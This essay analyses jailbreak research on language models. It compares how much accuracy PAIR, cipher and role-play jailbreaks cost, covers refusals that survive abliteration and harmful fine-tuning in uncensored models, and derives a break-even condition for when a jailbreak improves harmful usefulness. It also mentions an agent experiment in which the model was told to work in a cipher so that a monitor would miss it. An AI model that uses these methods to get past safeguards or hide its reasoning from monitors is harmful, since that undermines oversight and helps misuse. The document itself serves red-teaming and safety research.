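StrongREJECT's scores agreed closely with those of human raters, who had checked facts. But that comparison used 17 jailbreaks, and the sources Souly and colleagues list for them do not include the paper that introduced PAIR. The agreement may therefore not extend to answers obtained with PAIR.

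PAIR's judge could also have contributed to the high tax. Nikolić and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to rewrite the prompts and to decide when the jailbreak had succeeded. If the judge accepted any attempt at a solution, PAIR would have stopped at the first answer, right or wrong. Souly and colleagues describe PAIR as continuing until it gets a useful response. A stricter stopping rule could produce better answers from the same type of attack.

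#### Are the tasks too different?

PAIR's rewriting could do severe damage to maths problems but modest damage to many forbidden prompts. Changing a single number in a maths problem can make its one correct answer impossible to reach. A request for a misleading article can be reworded considerably without much harm, because many different articles would satisfy it. The StrongREJECT judge also gives partial credit, which maths problems marked against an answer key don't receive.

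The artificial refusals may have made this worse. Disguising that a question is about maths can help the attacking model get past an instruction not to do maths, but it can also obscure the information needed to solve the question. On EvilMath, the attacking model only had to make a story about bombs or drugs seem acceptable, so it could leave the arithmetic undisguised. Claude's much smaller losses on EvilMath fit this explanation, but they could also be due to differences between Claude and Llama.

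Arithmetic can't be the only reason, since on the biology questions PAIR also did much more damage than fine-tuning did. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the overestimation of jailbreak success to elaborate attacks whose responses drift from the original request. PAIR's repeated rewriting could cause this drift in any subject, though it would matter more where the answer depends on exact details.

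Both explanations are plausible, and a fairly simple experiment could distinguish between them. Researchers could use PAIR on questions with known answers, then score the responses with both an answer key and the StrongREJECT judge. If the judge gave wrong answers high scores, it would be failing to detect the damage. If it gave them low scores, the difference between the tasks would be the better explanation.

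The StrongREJECT software now includes a trial version of a suitable test. It turns the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry into open-ended ones and scores refusal, accuracy and quality separately. The documentation demonstrates the test on GPT-4o, using 20 biology questions and a jailbreak that asks the model to begin its answer agreeably. With the jailbreak, the weighted refusal rate fell from 0.56 to 0.46, while accuracy rose only from 0.35 to 0.39. Twenty questions are too few to support a conclusion about this jailbreak, and the demonstration doesn't include PAIR.

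More recent work has not resolved the disagreement. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses in more capable Claude models, but its 28 jailbreaks did not include PAIR, TAP or any other method that uses a language model to rewrite the question.

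## Whether more capable models lose less

Dolphin scored near zero under some jailbreaks because it could not read them. If stronger models lose little or nothing, the February result may be due more to Dolphin's limited ability than to its lack of refusals. Two studies that compared models of different ability had conflicting results. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues found that the largest of three Llama 3.1 models lost about as much accuracy as the two smaller ones. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that the loss was smaller in more capable Claude models and almost disappeared in the strongest one on most tests.

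### Three sizes of Llama

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether the jailbreak tax arises because weaker models are easily disrupted by small changes to a prompt. They made Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters refuse maths or biology questions, then measured the tax for each model. If this explanation were correct, the 405B model should have had the smallest tax.

The 405B model's accuracy loss stayed similarly high under most attacks. Only the added instruction to answer and many-shot prompting consistently preserved its accuracy. On biology questions, the attacks that overcame the most refusals, such as PAIR, also tended to reduce accuracy the most. The correlation was slight, but it fits the August StrongREJECT claim better than the 70B model's results do.

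The comparison has some weaknesses. To save computing time, the researchers ran only five of their eight attacks on the 405B model. The instruction to refuse also worked unevenly. Without a jailbreak, the 8B model refused 69.5% of the maths problems, the 70B model 99.6% and the 405B model 78.3%. PAIR may stop sooner on a model that refuses less, and so alter the question less, which could hide a real difference between the sizes or create a false one.

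The two larger models also had nearly the same ability on the school maths problems, with the 70B model normally solving 93.9% and the 405B model 95.1%. The test was so easy for both that it can't show much about the effect of greater ability.

### Five Claude models

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, all of them fixed templates. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers, and the other nine use role-play, inserted instructions or similar techniques.

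The researchers applied these templates to harmless multiple-choice questions from five tests, mostly in biology. Two were the biology part of WMDP, which Nikolić and colleagues had also used, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other three covered laboratory protocols, virology and the planning of DNA cloning (CloningScenarios). The models came from Anthropic's Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large) lines. The researchers ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before answering.

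The researchers combined each jailbreak with ten prompting strategies, such as answering at once, reasoning first or eliminating wrong options, and kept the best score, because an attacker would try several ways of asking. They did the same with the plain questions.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, plain → jailbroken | WMDP biology, plain → jailbroken | CloningScenarios, plain → jailbroken | Average relative loss, all five tests |
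|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

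The jailbroken figures are averages over all 28 jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues report the first and last entries in the final column, and the other four can be calculated from their accuracy figures.

The last two rows come from the same model, so the difference between them reflects how long it reasoned. On GPQA Diamond, extra thinking cut the relative loss from about 17% to under 6%. Even with the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking outscored Sonnet 4.5 without any on all five tests.

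Most of the loss that remained at maximum thinking came from CloningScenarios, where the model lost about 24.5% of its accuracy, compared with an average of 3.5% on the other four tests. Extra thinking raised its jailbroken score on CloningScenarios by 10.5 points but its plain score by 21.2, so the relative loss grew. This exception apparently rests on only 33 questions, since every plain score on the test is a multiple of 1/33, and the plain score's rise from 75.8% to 97.0% amounts to seven of them.

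An average over 28 jailbreaks also hides how much accuracy a model can lose to a single one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, on GPQA Diamond under two complex jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other, compared with 25% for guessing. Sonnet 4.5 had the same accuracy without a jailbreak in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but averaged 56.6% when jailbroken. A fairly capable model can therefore lose more than half its accuracy to a particular prompt.

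### Decoding, reasoning and length

Much of the improvement seems to come from decoding ciphers better. Zhu and colleagues examined GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and found that decoding success correlated strongly with task success (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The stronger models easily decoded common encodings such as Base64, but a few obscure ciphers were difficult for every model.

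Jailbreaks without ciphers, by contrast, caused much smaller losses in Sonnet 4 than in Haiku 4.5, and the losses mostly stayed below 10% from there on. Because about two-thirds of the collection consists of ciphers, the averages in the table depend heavily on how well the models decode them. A collection of mostly role-play jailbreaks would probably have produced smaller losses.

Once a model can read the question, how much reasoning the question requires appears to matter more. The researchers estimated how much reasoning each test requires by comparing a model's best plain score when it reasoned first with its score when it answered immediately. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks removed 21.8% of normal accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP.

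Sonnet 4.5 and both Opus models generally lost more on tests that needed more reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order). The correlation was only 0.30 for Haiku 4.5, which did badly on all five tests, probably because it often failed to decode the question at all. Five tests are too few to establish the pattern, and they also differ in subject and length.

This result seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that harder maths problems did not consistently raise the tax. But a problem's difficulty is not the same as the amount of reasoning it requires, and even the school maths problems require several steps. The Llama models may also have resembled Haiku 4.5, in that the damage occurred before the reasoning began.

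Models tended to lose more accuracy under longer jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt and the loss of accuracy. The relationship held separately among the ciphers (0.59) and the other jailbreaks (0.72), so the ciphers' length alone doesn't explain it. After accounting for length, the researchers found no clear effect of how unusual the text was. However, they didn't vary length on its own, and a long jailbreak usually also contains more instructions or a more laborious code.

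Length may also help explain the results on CloningScenarios. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to questions on this test, compared with about 1,300 to 2,200 on the other tests. The researchers limited each response to 16,384 tokens, so a model that decoded such a question character by character could have reached that limit before answering.

### Why the two studies may disagree

The most convincing explanation is that the studies used different kinds of jailbreak. Two of the five attacks on the 405B model, PAIR and TAP, rewrite the question, which can remove information needed to answer it.

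A simple model shows why ability might then make no difference. Suppose a model normally solves a share *a* of the problems, rewriting leaves a share *s* of them intact, and the model never solves a spoiled problem. Its jailbroken accuracy is *s* × *a*, so the tax is

(*a* − *s* × *a*) / *a* = 1 − *s*

The model's ability cancels out, so if rewriting spoils half the problems, a weak model and a strong one both lose 50%. With a cipher, the information is still in the prompt, and *s* becomes the share of questions the model decodes. A better model decodes more, which lowers its tax.

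This can't be the whole explanation, because translation also lowered the 405B model's accuracy, and a larger model should generally read foreign languages better. The range of ability tested probably matters too. The 405B model normally answered 82.8% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and Haiku 4.5 answered 82.2%. The two studies prompted the models differently, but the strongest Llama roughly matched the weakest Claude on this test. The improvement may begin at about the level of ability where Nikolić and colleagues stopped testing.

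They also varied only model size within one generation. The Claude models come from several releases, and Anthropic may have changed much more than size between releases. "More capable" in the 2026 study therefore includes better training and longer reasoning, which a larger Llama 3.1 model doesn't necessarily have.

How a study counts unanswered questions could affect whether it finds that more capable models lose less accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) calculated accuracy only over the questions that a jailbroken model answered, whereas Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted every question. Suppose two models normally score 80%, and under a jailbreak both get 72% of their answers right, but the weaker one answers half the questions and the stronger one answers 95%. By the 2025 method, both lose 10% of their normal accuracy. By the 2026 method, the weaker model scores 36% and loses 55%,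 while the stronger scores 68.4% and loses 14.5%.

A drawback of counting every question is that any refusal of a harmless question inside a jailbreak prompt would count as lost accuracy, as in the GPT-4o test, even though an uncensored model might have answered it.

The ten prompting strategies probably helped the stronger models most. Under a jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 most often did best when it answered immediately, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking most often did best when told to decode the whole prompt first. Nikolić and colleagues did not search for the best prompt, so they may have missed some of what the 405B model could do. Choosing the best of ten scores also favours lucky results, especially on a test with 33 questions, but the scores without a jailbreak had the same advantage.

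Together, the results support a narrower claim than either study's headline, that greater ability reduces the damage from jailbreaks that leave the whole question recoverable, at least in Claude models. There is no good evidence that greater ability helps when another model has distorted the question while rewriting it. Running PAIR and TAP on the same Claude models would test this directly.

### Tasks that take many steps

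An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using software tools such as web search and email. A jailbreak that barely affects single answers might still ruin an agent's work if mistakes add up. The first substantial test, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), found little sign of this. It used 110 harmful tasks, each requiring two to eight simulated tools, and a harmless counterpart for each. The results were scored mainly with fixed checks, such as whether the agent used the right tools in the right order.

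With a single jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it attempted, compared with 82.0% on the harmless versions without the jailbreak. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. The harmful and harmless tasks may differ slightly in difficulty, so models that already accepted nearly all the harmful tasks provide a cleaner comparison:

| Model | Refusals, asked directly | Score, asked directly | Score with the jailbreak |
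|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Small 2 | 7.2% | 72.0% | 72.7% |

Although none of these models is uncensored, they behaved much like uncensored models on these tasks, and the jailbreak made almost no difference. Mistral Small 2's refusals fell from 7.2% to 0.8%, but its score on the tasks it attempted fell from 75.8% to 73.0%, which pushed its overall result in the opposite direction. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

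The AgentHarm tasks are fairly basic, and the one template left the request readable. Zhu and colleagues ran a harder test on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, the closest recent test to the Dolphin experiment. The agent had to complete 30 open-ended biology tasks by using tools, delegating work to other agents and combining the results into a final answer.

Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks, five with ciphers and four without, reduced that score by an average of 40%, which would leave it at about 35%. ROT13 reduced the score by only 1.7%, but every other jailbreak reduced it by at least 10%, and the largest reduction, 75.6%, came from a jailbreak that used no cipher. On the single-question tests, the researchers put the loss for Opus 4.6 at 8–15%.

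The design makes the cipher results hard to apply to an uncensored model. At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain English. The researchers expected an outside monitor to catch this, so they told the agent to work in the cipher throughout. It complied in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Much of the loss may therefore come from having to reason in the cipher. Someone running an uncensored model privately has no monitor to evade, and so no reason to make the model work this way.

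The four jailbreaks without ciphers are more relevant, since they also caused losses of at least 10%. The researchers attribute one of these losses to the added text displacing the task instructions, rather than to the model becoming less able, but a user would still get a worse result. The individual percentages are imprecise because each jailbreak was tested on 30 tasks, and Zhu and colleagues call the whole experiment preliminary. An attacker who adapted the prompts to agents more carefully might lose less.

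They also found that attacks optimized against deployed filters can evade them while the model loses almost no accuracy on single questions, so they advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

### Small and large uncensored models

Neither study tested an uncensored open model, so applying their findings to these models is inference. Uncensored open models range from small to large, and many people use compressed versions, which need less memory but may answer somewhat less well. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed versions on Hugging Face.

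A small uncensored model probably loses a lot of accuracy on any jailbreak it has to decode. Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy on average even with the best of ten prompting strategies, and many small open models are weaker than Haiku 4.5. Dolphin's near-zero scores on encoded text fit this pattern. A large, recent model that can reason at length should lose much less, provided removing its refusals did not damage its reasoning. If it resembles the stronger Claude models, it might lose only a few percent on a single question with a readable jailbreak, though possibly much more on a long task.

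Zhu and colleagues report average accuracy for 30 combinations of model setting and test, and the jailbreaks did not raise it above the score without a jailbreak in any of them. The closest result was a tie, for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking on the questions about laboratory protocols. A jailbreak may do almost no harm to the answers of a more capable uncensored model, but greater capability is no reason to expect the jailbreak to improve them.

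A smaller loss makes the model's remaining refusals more important. Suppose a jailbreak removes every refusal and lowers the value of harmful answers by the same proportion as accuracy on these tests. With Haiku 4.5's average loss, the jailbreak would help only if the model had been refusing more than about 33% of requests. With the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, a refusal rate of just over 7.7% would be enough.

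## Remaining refusals, and when a jailbreak still helps

A jailbreak is most likely to improve an uncensored model's results by getting answers to requests the model still refuses. Some uncensored models refuse almost nothing, while others still refuse a large share of harmful requests. That share limits how much a jailbreak can help. If it is small, even slight damage to the model's other answers can outweigh the benefit.

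### How many refusals remain

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) describes how two methods reduced refusals in six open models, three of them ordinary chat models and three reasoning models. The methods were weight editing (abliteration) and fine-tuning on harmful examples that contained jailbreaks. The table gives the reported refusal rates on StrongREJECT questions.

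| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% |

All twelve altered models could reasonably be called uncensored, yet their refusal rates range from 9.9% to 70.6%. Fine-tuning and editing removed refusals about equally well overall. The average refusal rate was 31% after fine-tuning and 32% after editing, and each method left fewer refusals than the other in three of the six models.

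These percentages probably include more than refusals. Halloran scored the responses with a version of Google's small Gemma model fine-tuned for StrongREJECT, which rates how useful a response is instead of deciding whether the model refused. The paper doesn't explain how these scores became refusal rates. Halloran may have subtracted the average score from 1, or counted the responses that scored below some cut-off. With either method, poor answers would raise the refusal rate. If a model refused nothing and its answers scored 0.75 on average, the first method would give it a refusal rate of 25%.

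The starting figure for Qwen2.5-14B may be an example of this. Halloran calls it an instruction-tuned model but lists it under the name of the base version, and a base model can easily fail to answer a question without refusing it. The true refusal rates are therefore likely to be somewhat lower than those in the table. Poor answers can't explain most of the 70.6% for the edited Qwen3-4B reasoning model, though. The same model's rate fell to 34.8% after harmful fine-tuning, so it was evidently able to answer many of the questions that the edited version did not.

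*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) counted refusals more directly. Young edited the weights of ten open models by several methods, producing 42 edited models, and gave each one 972 harmful prompts. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. The original models refused 80.2% of the prompts on average, and the edited models refused 31.5%. Refusal rates for individual edited models ranged from 0.6% to 90.1%, although the highest rate came from an edit that failed.

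Young limited how far each edit could change the model's response to harmless prompts, so these models may refuse more than the ones people download. Eight publicly released models that Young tested in the same way refused 6.4% of the prompts on average. The sample is small and may be unrepresentative, but it suggests that many popular uncensored models have few refusals left for a jailbreak to remove.

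This figure depends on how refusals are counted. Keyword matching found refusal phrases in 22.9% of the responses from the eight public models, more than three times WildGuard's figure. Young attributes much of the difference to warnings and disclaimers late in long answers, which a keyword search counts as refusals even when the model has complied. Keyword matching therefore probably overstates refusals here, although it overstated compliance in the earlier jailbreak studies. WildGuard may also have mislabeled some responses, since nobody checked the labels by hand.

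A model may avoid a request without refusing it. In Young's main experiment, a second classifier judged only 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals to be harmful. The rest could include safer alternatives to what the user asked for, or attempts that were too poor or incomplete to count. A jailbreak could help more than the refusal rate suggests if many of them were safer alternatives, but not if they were failed attempts.

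### Why some refusals survive

An edited model's remaining refusals partly depend on how its developer trained it. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open models before and after an edit to their internal activity. Six were versions of SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Another team had trained each version on differently prepared data. One version learned from unfiltered text and another only from text that a classifier had rated safe. Others also learned from unsafe text rewritten as educational material, from labels that marked harmful content, or from examples of refusals. The last version combined all of these.

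Each model responded to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 judged whether it had refused. On a small subset, GPT-5's labels closely matched those of two people. The SmolLM2 version trained on filtered text and educational rewrites refused the most harmful prompts before the edit, but the edit removed many of those refusals. The version that combined every type of data kept nearly all of its refusals. A model's refusal rate before editing therefore doesn't reliably predict how many refusals will remain afterwards.

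Agnihotri and colleagues think the combined training spread the signs of harmfulness across many features inside the model, so that removing one direction left others in place. Their results fit this explanation, but the team did not measure how widely the signs were spread. They also call training on refusals alone the most fragile approach, although none of the SmolLM2 versions was trained that way. Adding refusals to the rewritten text made the model more resistant to the edit.

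With only 50 harmful prompts, the margin of error on a refusal rate can be as high as 14 percentage points. More seriously, the researchers used the same standard edit on every model, so some models may have kept their refusals because the edit suited them badly. A Qwen3 model lost no refusals in their test, but Halloran's edit cut the refusal rate of a Qwen3 chat model from 99.4% to 38.7%. The models and questions were not identical, but the contrast suggests that a model that resists one edit may not resist others.

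How often an uncensored model still refuses also depends partly on chance. Young repeated ten of the edits with the same model and method but a different random starting point for the automated search. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2. Two uncensored versions of the same model can therefore differ widely in how many refusals remain for a jailbreak to overcome, even if their makers used the same software.

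Reasoning models kept more of their refusals under weight editing. In Halloran's tests, editing cut the refusal rate by an average of 74.4% in the three chat models but only 29.3% in the three reasoning models. Harmful fine-tuning affected the two groups more evenly, cutting the rate by 62.3% in chat models and 45.3% in reasoning models. Young points to research suggesting that refusals can also come from a model's written reasoning, which might explain why editing its internal activity is less effective. Three models of each kind are too few to be sure. Two of the reasoning models also started with much lower refusal rates than their chat counterparts, so there were fewer refusals to remove.

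The remaining refusals aren't spread evenly across subjects either. Many of Young's edited models refused none of the 200 requests for malicious code, but all of them refused some of the other prompts. An average refusal rate can therefore describe a model that answers everything on one subject and often refuses on another. A jailbreak might have only drawbacks on the first subject but help on the second.

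### The break-even condition

Willingness multiplied by answer quality gives the expected usefulness of a model's responses, so it also gives the point at which a jailbreak starts to do more harm than good to the user's aim. Let *w* and *q* be willingness and answer quality without the jailbreak, and *w′* and *q′* the same quantities with it. The jailbreak helps if

*w′* × *q′* > *w* × *q*

Dividing both sides by *w* × *q′* gives

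*w′* / *w* > *q* / *q′*

In words, willingness must rise by a larger factor than answer quality falls. Willingness can't exceed 1, so the left side can be at most 1/*w*. A jailbreak can therefore help only if

*q′* / *q* > *w*

A jailbreak helps only if the percentage of answer quality lost is smaller than the percentage of requests the model was refusing without it.

Suppose an uncensored model attempts 90% of harmful requests with an average quality of 0.8. Its expected usefulness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a jailbreak removes every refusal but lowers answer quality by 15%, to 0.68, expected usefulness falls to 1 × 0.68 = 0.68. In this example, any quality loss above 10% would make the jailbreak reduce expected usefulness.

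If the model attempts only 30% of requests, with the same quality, its expected usefulness is 0.24. A jailbreak that removed every refusal would raise this to 0.40 even if it halved answer quality. The user would be worse off only if quality fell by more than 70%.

These limits assume that the jailbreak removes every refusal. If it removes only half of them, it can afford to do less damage:

| Starting willingness | Largest affordable loss of quality, all refusals removed | Largest affordable loss of quality, half of refusals removed | Gain if all refusals go and quality is unchanged |
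|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 54% | 233% |

When a model rarely refuses, a jailbreak can worsen the result far more than it can improve it. At a willingness of 0.9, even a perfect jailbreak could improve the result by only 11%, while one that produced gibberish would reduce it to zero.

#### Applying it to real models

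The eight public models in Young's study refused 6.4% of the prompts on average, so using a jailbreak on a typical one would help only if it reduced answer quality by less than 6.4%. The strongest Claude setting in Zhu and colleagues' experiments lost an average of 7.7% of its accuracy. If a very capable uncensored model lost the same share, using a jailbreak on every request would leave the user slightly worse off. But if the true refusal rate were the keyword figure of 22.9%, the same jailbreak could be a clear improvement, so an error in counting refusals can reverse the conclusion.

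A prompt that lowers answer quality might still be worthwhile on a model that refuses more often. Asking for poems lowered Dolphin's score by about 35%. Halloran's edited Qwen3-4B reasoning model has a reported refusal rate of 70.6%, or a willingness of 0.294. If that rate is accurate and the poem format would lower the model's quality by the same share, the jailbreak would help only if it raised willingness above 0.294 / 0.65, or about 0.45, which means a refusal rate below about 55%. The edited Llama-3.1-8B model started with a refusal rate of 9.9%, so the same prompt would lower its score even if it removed every refusal.

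There is some direct evidence that jailbreaks can help when a model has lost only part of its refusals. Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts raised the scores of some such models.

Mistral Small 2's results on AgentHarm, which tests models on harmful tasks that use software tools, also fit the condition. With the jailbreak, its willingness rose by a factor of 1.07 and the quality of its attempts fell by a factor of 1.04, so the condition predicts the slight gain in its overall score. However, a gain that small could be due to chance.

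#### What the averages leave out

The condition treats answer quality as one average, but the requests a model still refuses may also be the ones it answers worst. Separating the two groups makes the effect clearer. The jailbreak helps if the value of the newly unlocked answers is greater than the value lost from the answers the user could already get:

(*w′* − *w*) × *q*ₙ > *w* × (*q* − *q*ₒ)

Here *q*ₙ is the average quality of the new answers, and *q*ₒ is the quality of the old ones once the jailbreak is added. In the example with a willingness of 0.9 and a quality of 0.8, suppose the jailbreak gets the model to answer the last tenth of the requests, but with a quality of only 0.4. The gain is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which offsets a quality drop of about 0.044 across the 90% of requests that the model already answered. The jailbreak therefore helps only if it lowers the quality of those answers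 by less than about 5.6%, compared with 10% in the simpler calculation.

A developer might have filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data, as in some of the SmolLM2 versions, so the model could contain little information about the subjects it still refuses to discuss. Removing the refusal would then produce an answer of little value. Agnihotri and colleagues recorded only whether the models refused, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

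The calculation also assumes that the user adds the jailbreak to every request, as researchers do in experiments. But a refusal is usually easy to recognize, so someone could use the jailbreak only after seeing one, which would leave the model's other answers unaffected. A jailbreak that lowers a model's average score across all questions may therefore still get an answer to a particular request that the model would otherwise refuse.

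### The quality cost of removing refusals

When an uncensored model gives a bad answer to a jailbroken question, the cause may be the jailbreak, or it may be earlier damage from the process that removed the model's refusals. A researcher who compares the jailbroken answers with the original model's answers can easily confuse the two.

Suppose the original model answers 80% of a set of harmless questions correctly, while the uncensored version answers 72% correctly when asked plainly and 63% with a jailbreak. The total relative drop in accuracy is 21%, but part of that came from uncensoring the model. The jailbreak itself caused a relative drop of 12.5%, from 72% to 63%. If the uncensored model refuses 15% of harmful requests, and the jailbreak reduces the quality of harmful answers by the same 12.5%, a jailbreak that removed all those refusals would help slightly. A researcher who used the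 21% figure would reach the opposite conclusion.

The earlier damage drops out of the break-even condition because it affects the model's answers both with and without the jailbreak. But it greatly affects how useful the uncensored model is without a jailbreak.

Halloran measured this damage with seven tests of common sense, general knowledge and instruction-following. Performance fell by an average of 13.4% after harmful fine-tuning but only 2.2% after weight editing. Instruction-following declined most after fine-tuning. The six models' average score on that test fell from about 66% to 36%, whereas after weight editing it was 67%.

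The Qwen3-4B reasoning model was an exception. It lost 2.8% after fine-tuning and 5.4% after editing, although the paper describes fine-tuning as the more damaging method across all the models. Editing also left this model with most of its refusals.

Hallucination rose mainly after harmful fine-tuning. Halloran tested models on questions about common misconceptions and on summaries of city council meetings, which a language model checked against the transcripts. After fine-tuning, the error rate rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points on the questions and 41.2 on the summaries. After editing, it rose by 3.6 points on the questions and fell by 1.7 on the summaries. The increase in hallucination matters most when a harmful request calls for facts or instructions.

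These results come from one fine-tuning recipe, and its data and settings may have caused some of the damage. Murphy and colleagues found that three of the four OpenAI models they tested scored about as well on general knowledge after similar training as before. The 13.4% average is also a poor estimate for Dolphin, whose developer fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations with the refusals removed.

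Weight editing usually does little damage to a model's abilities, but not always. In Young's 42 models, the average change across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. An earlier comparison by the same researcher, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), reports that one model fell 18.81 points to 52.08% on school maths problems after editing with one tool, but scored 72.40% when edited with another. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from how the first tool edited the model, not from the absence of refusals.

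Standard tests can also miss changes in how a model expresses itself. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their edited versions predict each week whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall. None of the models refused any of the 21,600 predictions, but the edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in one family and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words that express uncertainty when asked to criticize their own decisions, although Fafuła chose the word list after collecting the data.

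If answers to harmful questions change in the same way, they might sound more convincing after the edit without being more accurate. The StrongREJECT judge doesn't score accuracy, so it could then miss some of the damage done by the edit. Comparing plain and jailbroken prompts on the same edited model would largely avoid this problem.

Removing a model's refusals may also increase the damage a jailbreak does to its answers. Many jailbreaks are long or awkward instructions, and harmful fine-tuning made Halloran's models much worse at following instructions. Such a model might lose more answer quality under a jailbreak than the original would. If so, a jailbreak tax measured on the original would be too low for the uncensored model. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving an original model and its uncensored version the same harmless questions, with and without the same jailbreaks.

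Anyone running such a test would also need to check the files that come with the uncensored model. Fafuła found that one public edited model included an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled the system prompt. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. Without that check, the formatting fault would have looked like an effect of removing refusals.

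## What jailbreaks add when uncensored models can be downloaded

A StrongREJECT score measures how useful an answer looks, but it doesn't measure whether the answer would help someone do harm they couldn't have done otherwise. A detailed answer adds little if the person could have found the same information online in ten minutes. Researchers call the extra ability to do harm that a tool gives someone "uplift". Uplift is relative to an alternative, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless the researcher states what the person would have used instead.

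### Uplift over what?

One way to measure uplift is to subtract one chance of completing a task from another:

uplift = chance of success with the tool − chance of success with the alternative

Jailbreaks and uncensored models involve three comparisons that are easy to confuse. We can compare an uncensored model with and without a jailbreak. We can compare an uncensored open model with a jailbroken closed model, which is more capable but runs only on its developer's terms. Or we can compare either model with an ordinary web search. Some invented figures show how much the choice matters:

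| What the person can use (invented figures) | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| Web search | 20% |
| Web search and an uncensored open model | 26% |
| The same, with a jailbreak added to every request | 24% |
| Web search and a jailbroken closed model | 32% |

Here the jailbreak has an uplift of −2 points when applied to the uncensored model. The jailbroken closed model has an uplift of 12 points over web search, but only 6 over the uncensored model. Comparing the closed model's jailbroken answers only with its refusals would count everything in those answers as the jailbreak's effect, including help the person could have gotten by downloading the uncensored model for free.

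### Jailbroken closed models and uncensored open ones

In their February 2024 paper, Souly and colleagues noted that anyone could already download Dolphin and similar models, but that these were less capable than the leading closed models. They concluded that most of the potential for misusing jailbreak prompts lay in closed models. They knew of no real-world harm from jailbreaks beyond minor damage to technology companies' reputations.

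This argument depends on closed models being well ahead, but their lead is now short. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average overall lag of open models at four months in May 2026, which it compares with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rated the Chinese open model about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

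Open models lag closed models by a similar amount in hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models AISI tested in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the lag has grown since the summer.

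A few months can still make a large difference on a hard task. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 typically stalled at about step 11. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that Kimi K3, a newer open model, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

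Retrying could make up much of that difference. If Kimi K3 succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, nine attempts would give it about a 61% chance of at least one success. However, one success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the success rate, and the simulated network has no defenders who might notice the failed attempts.

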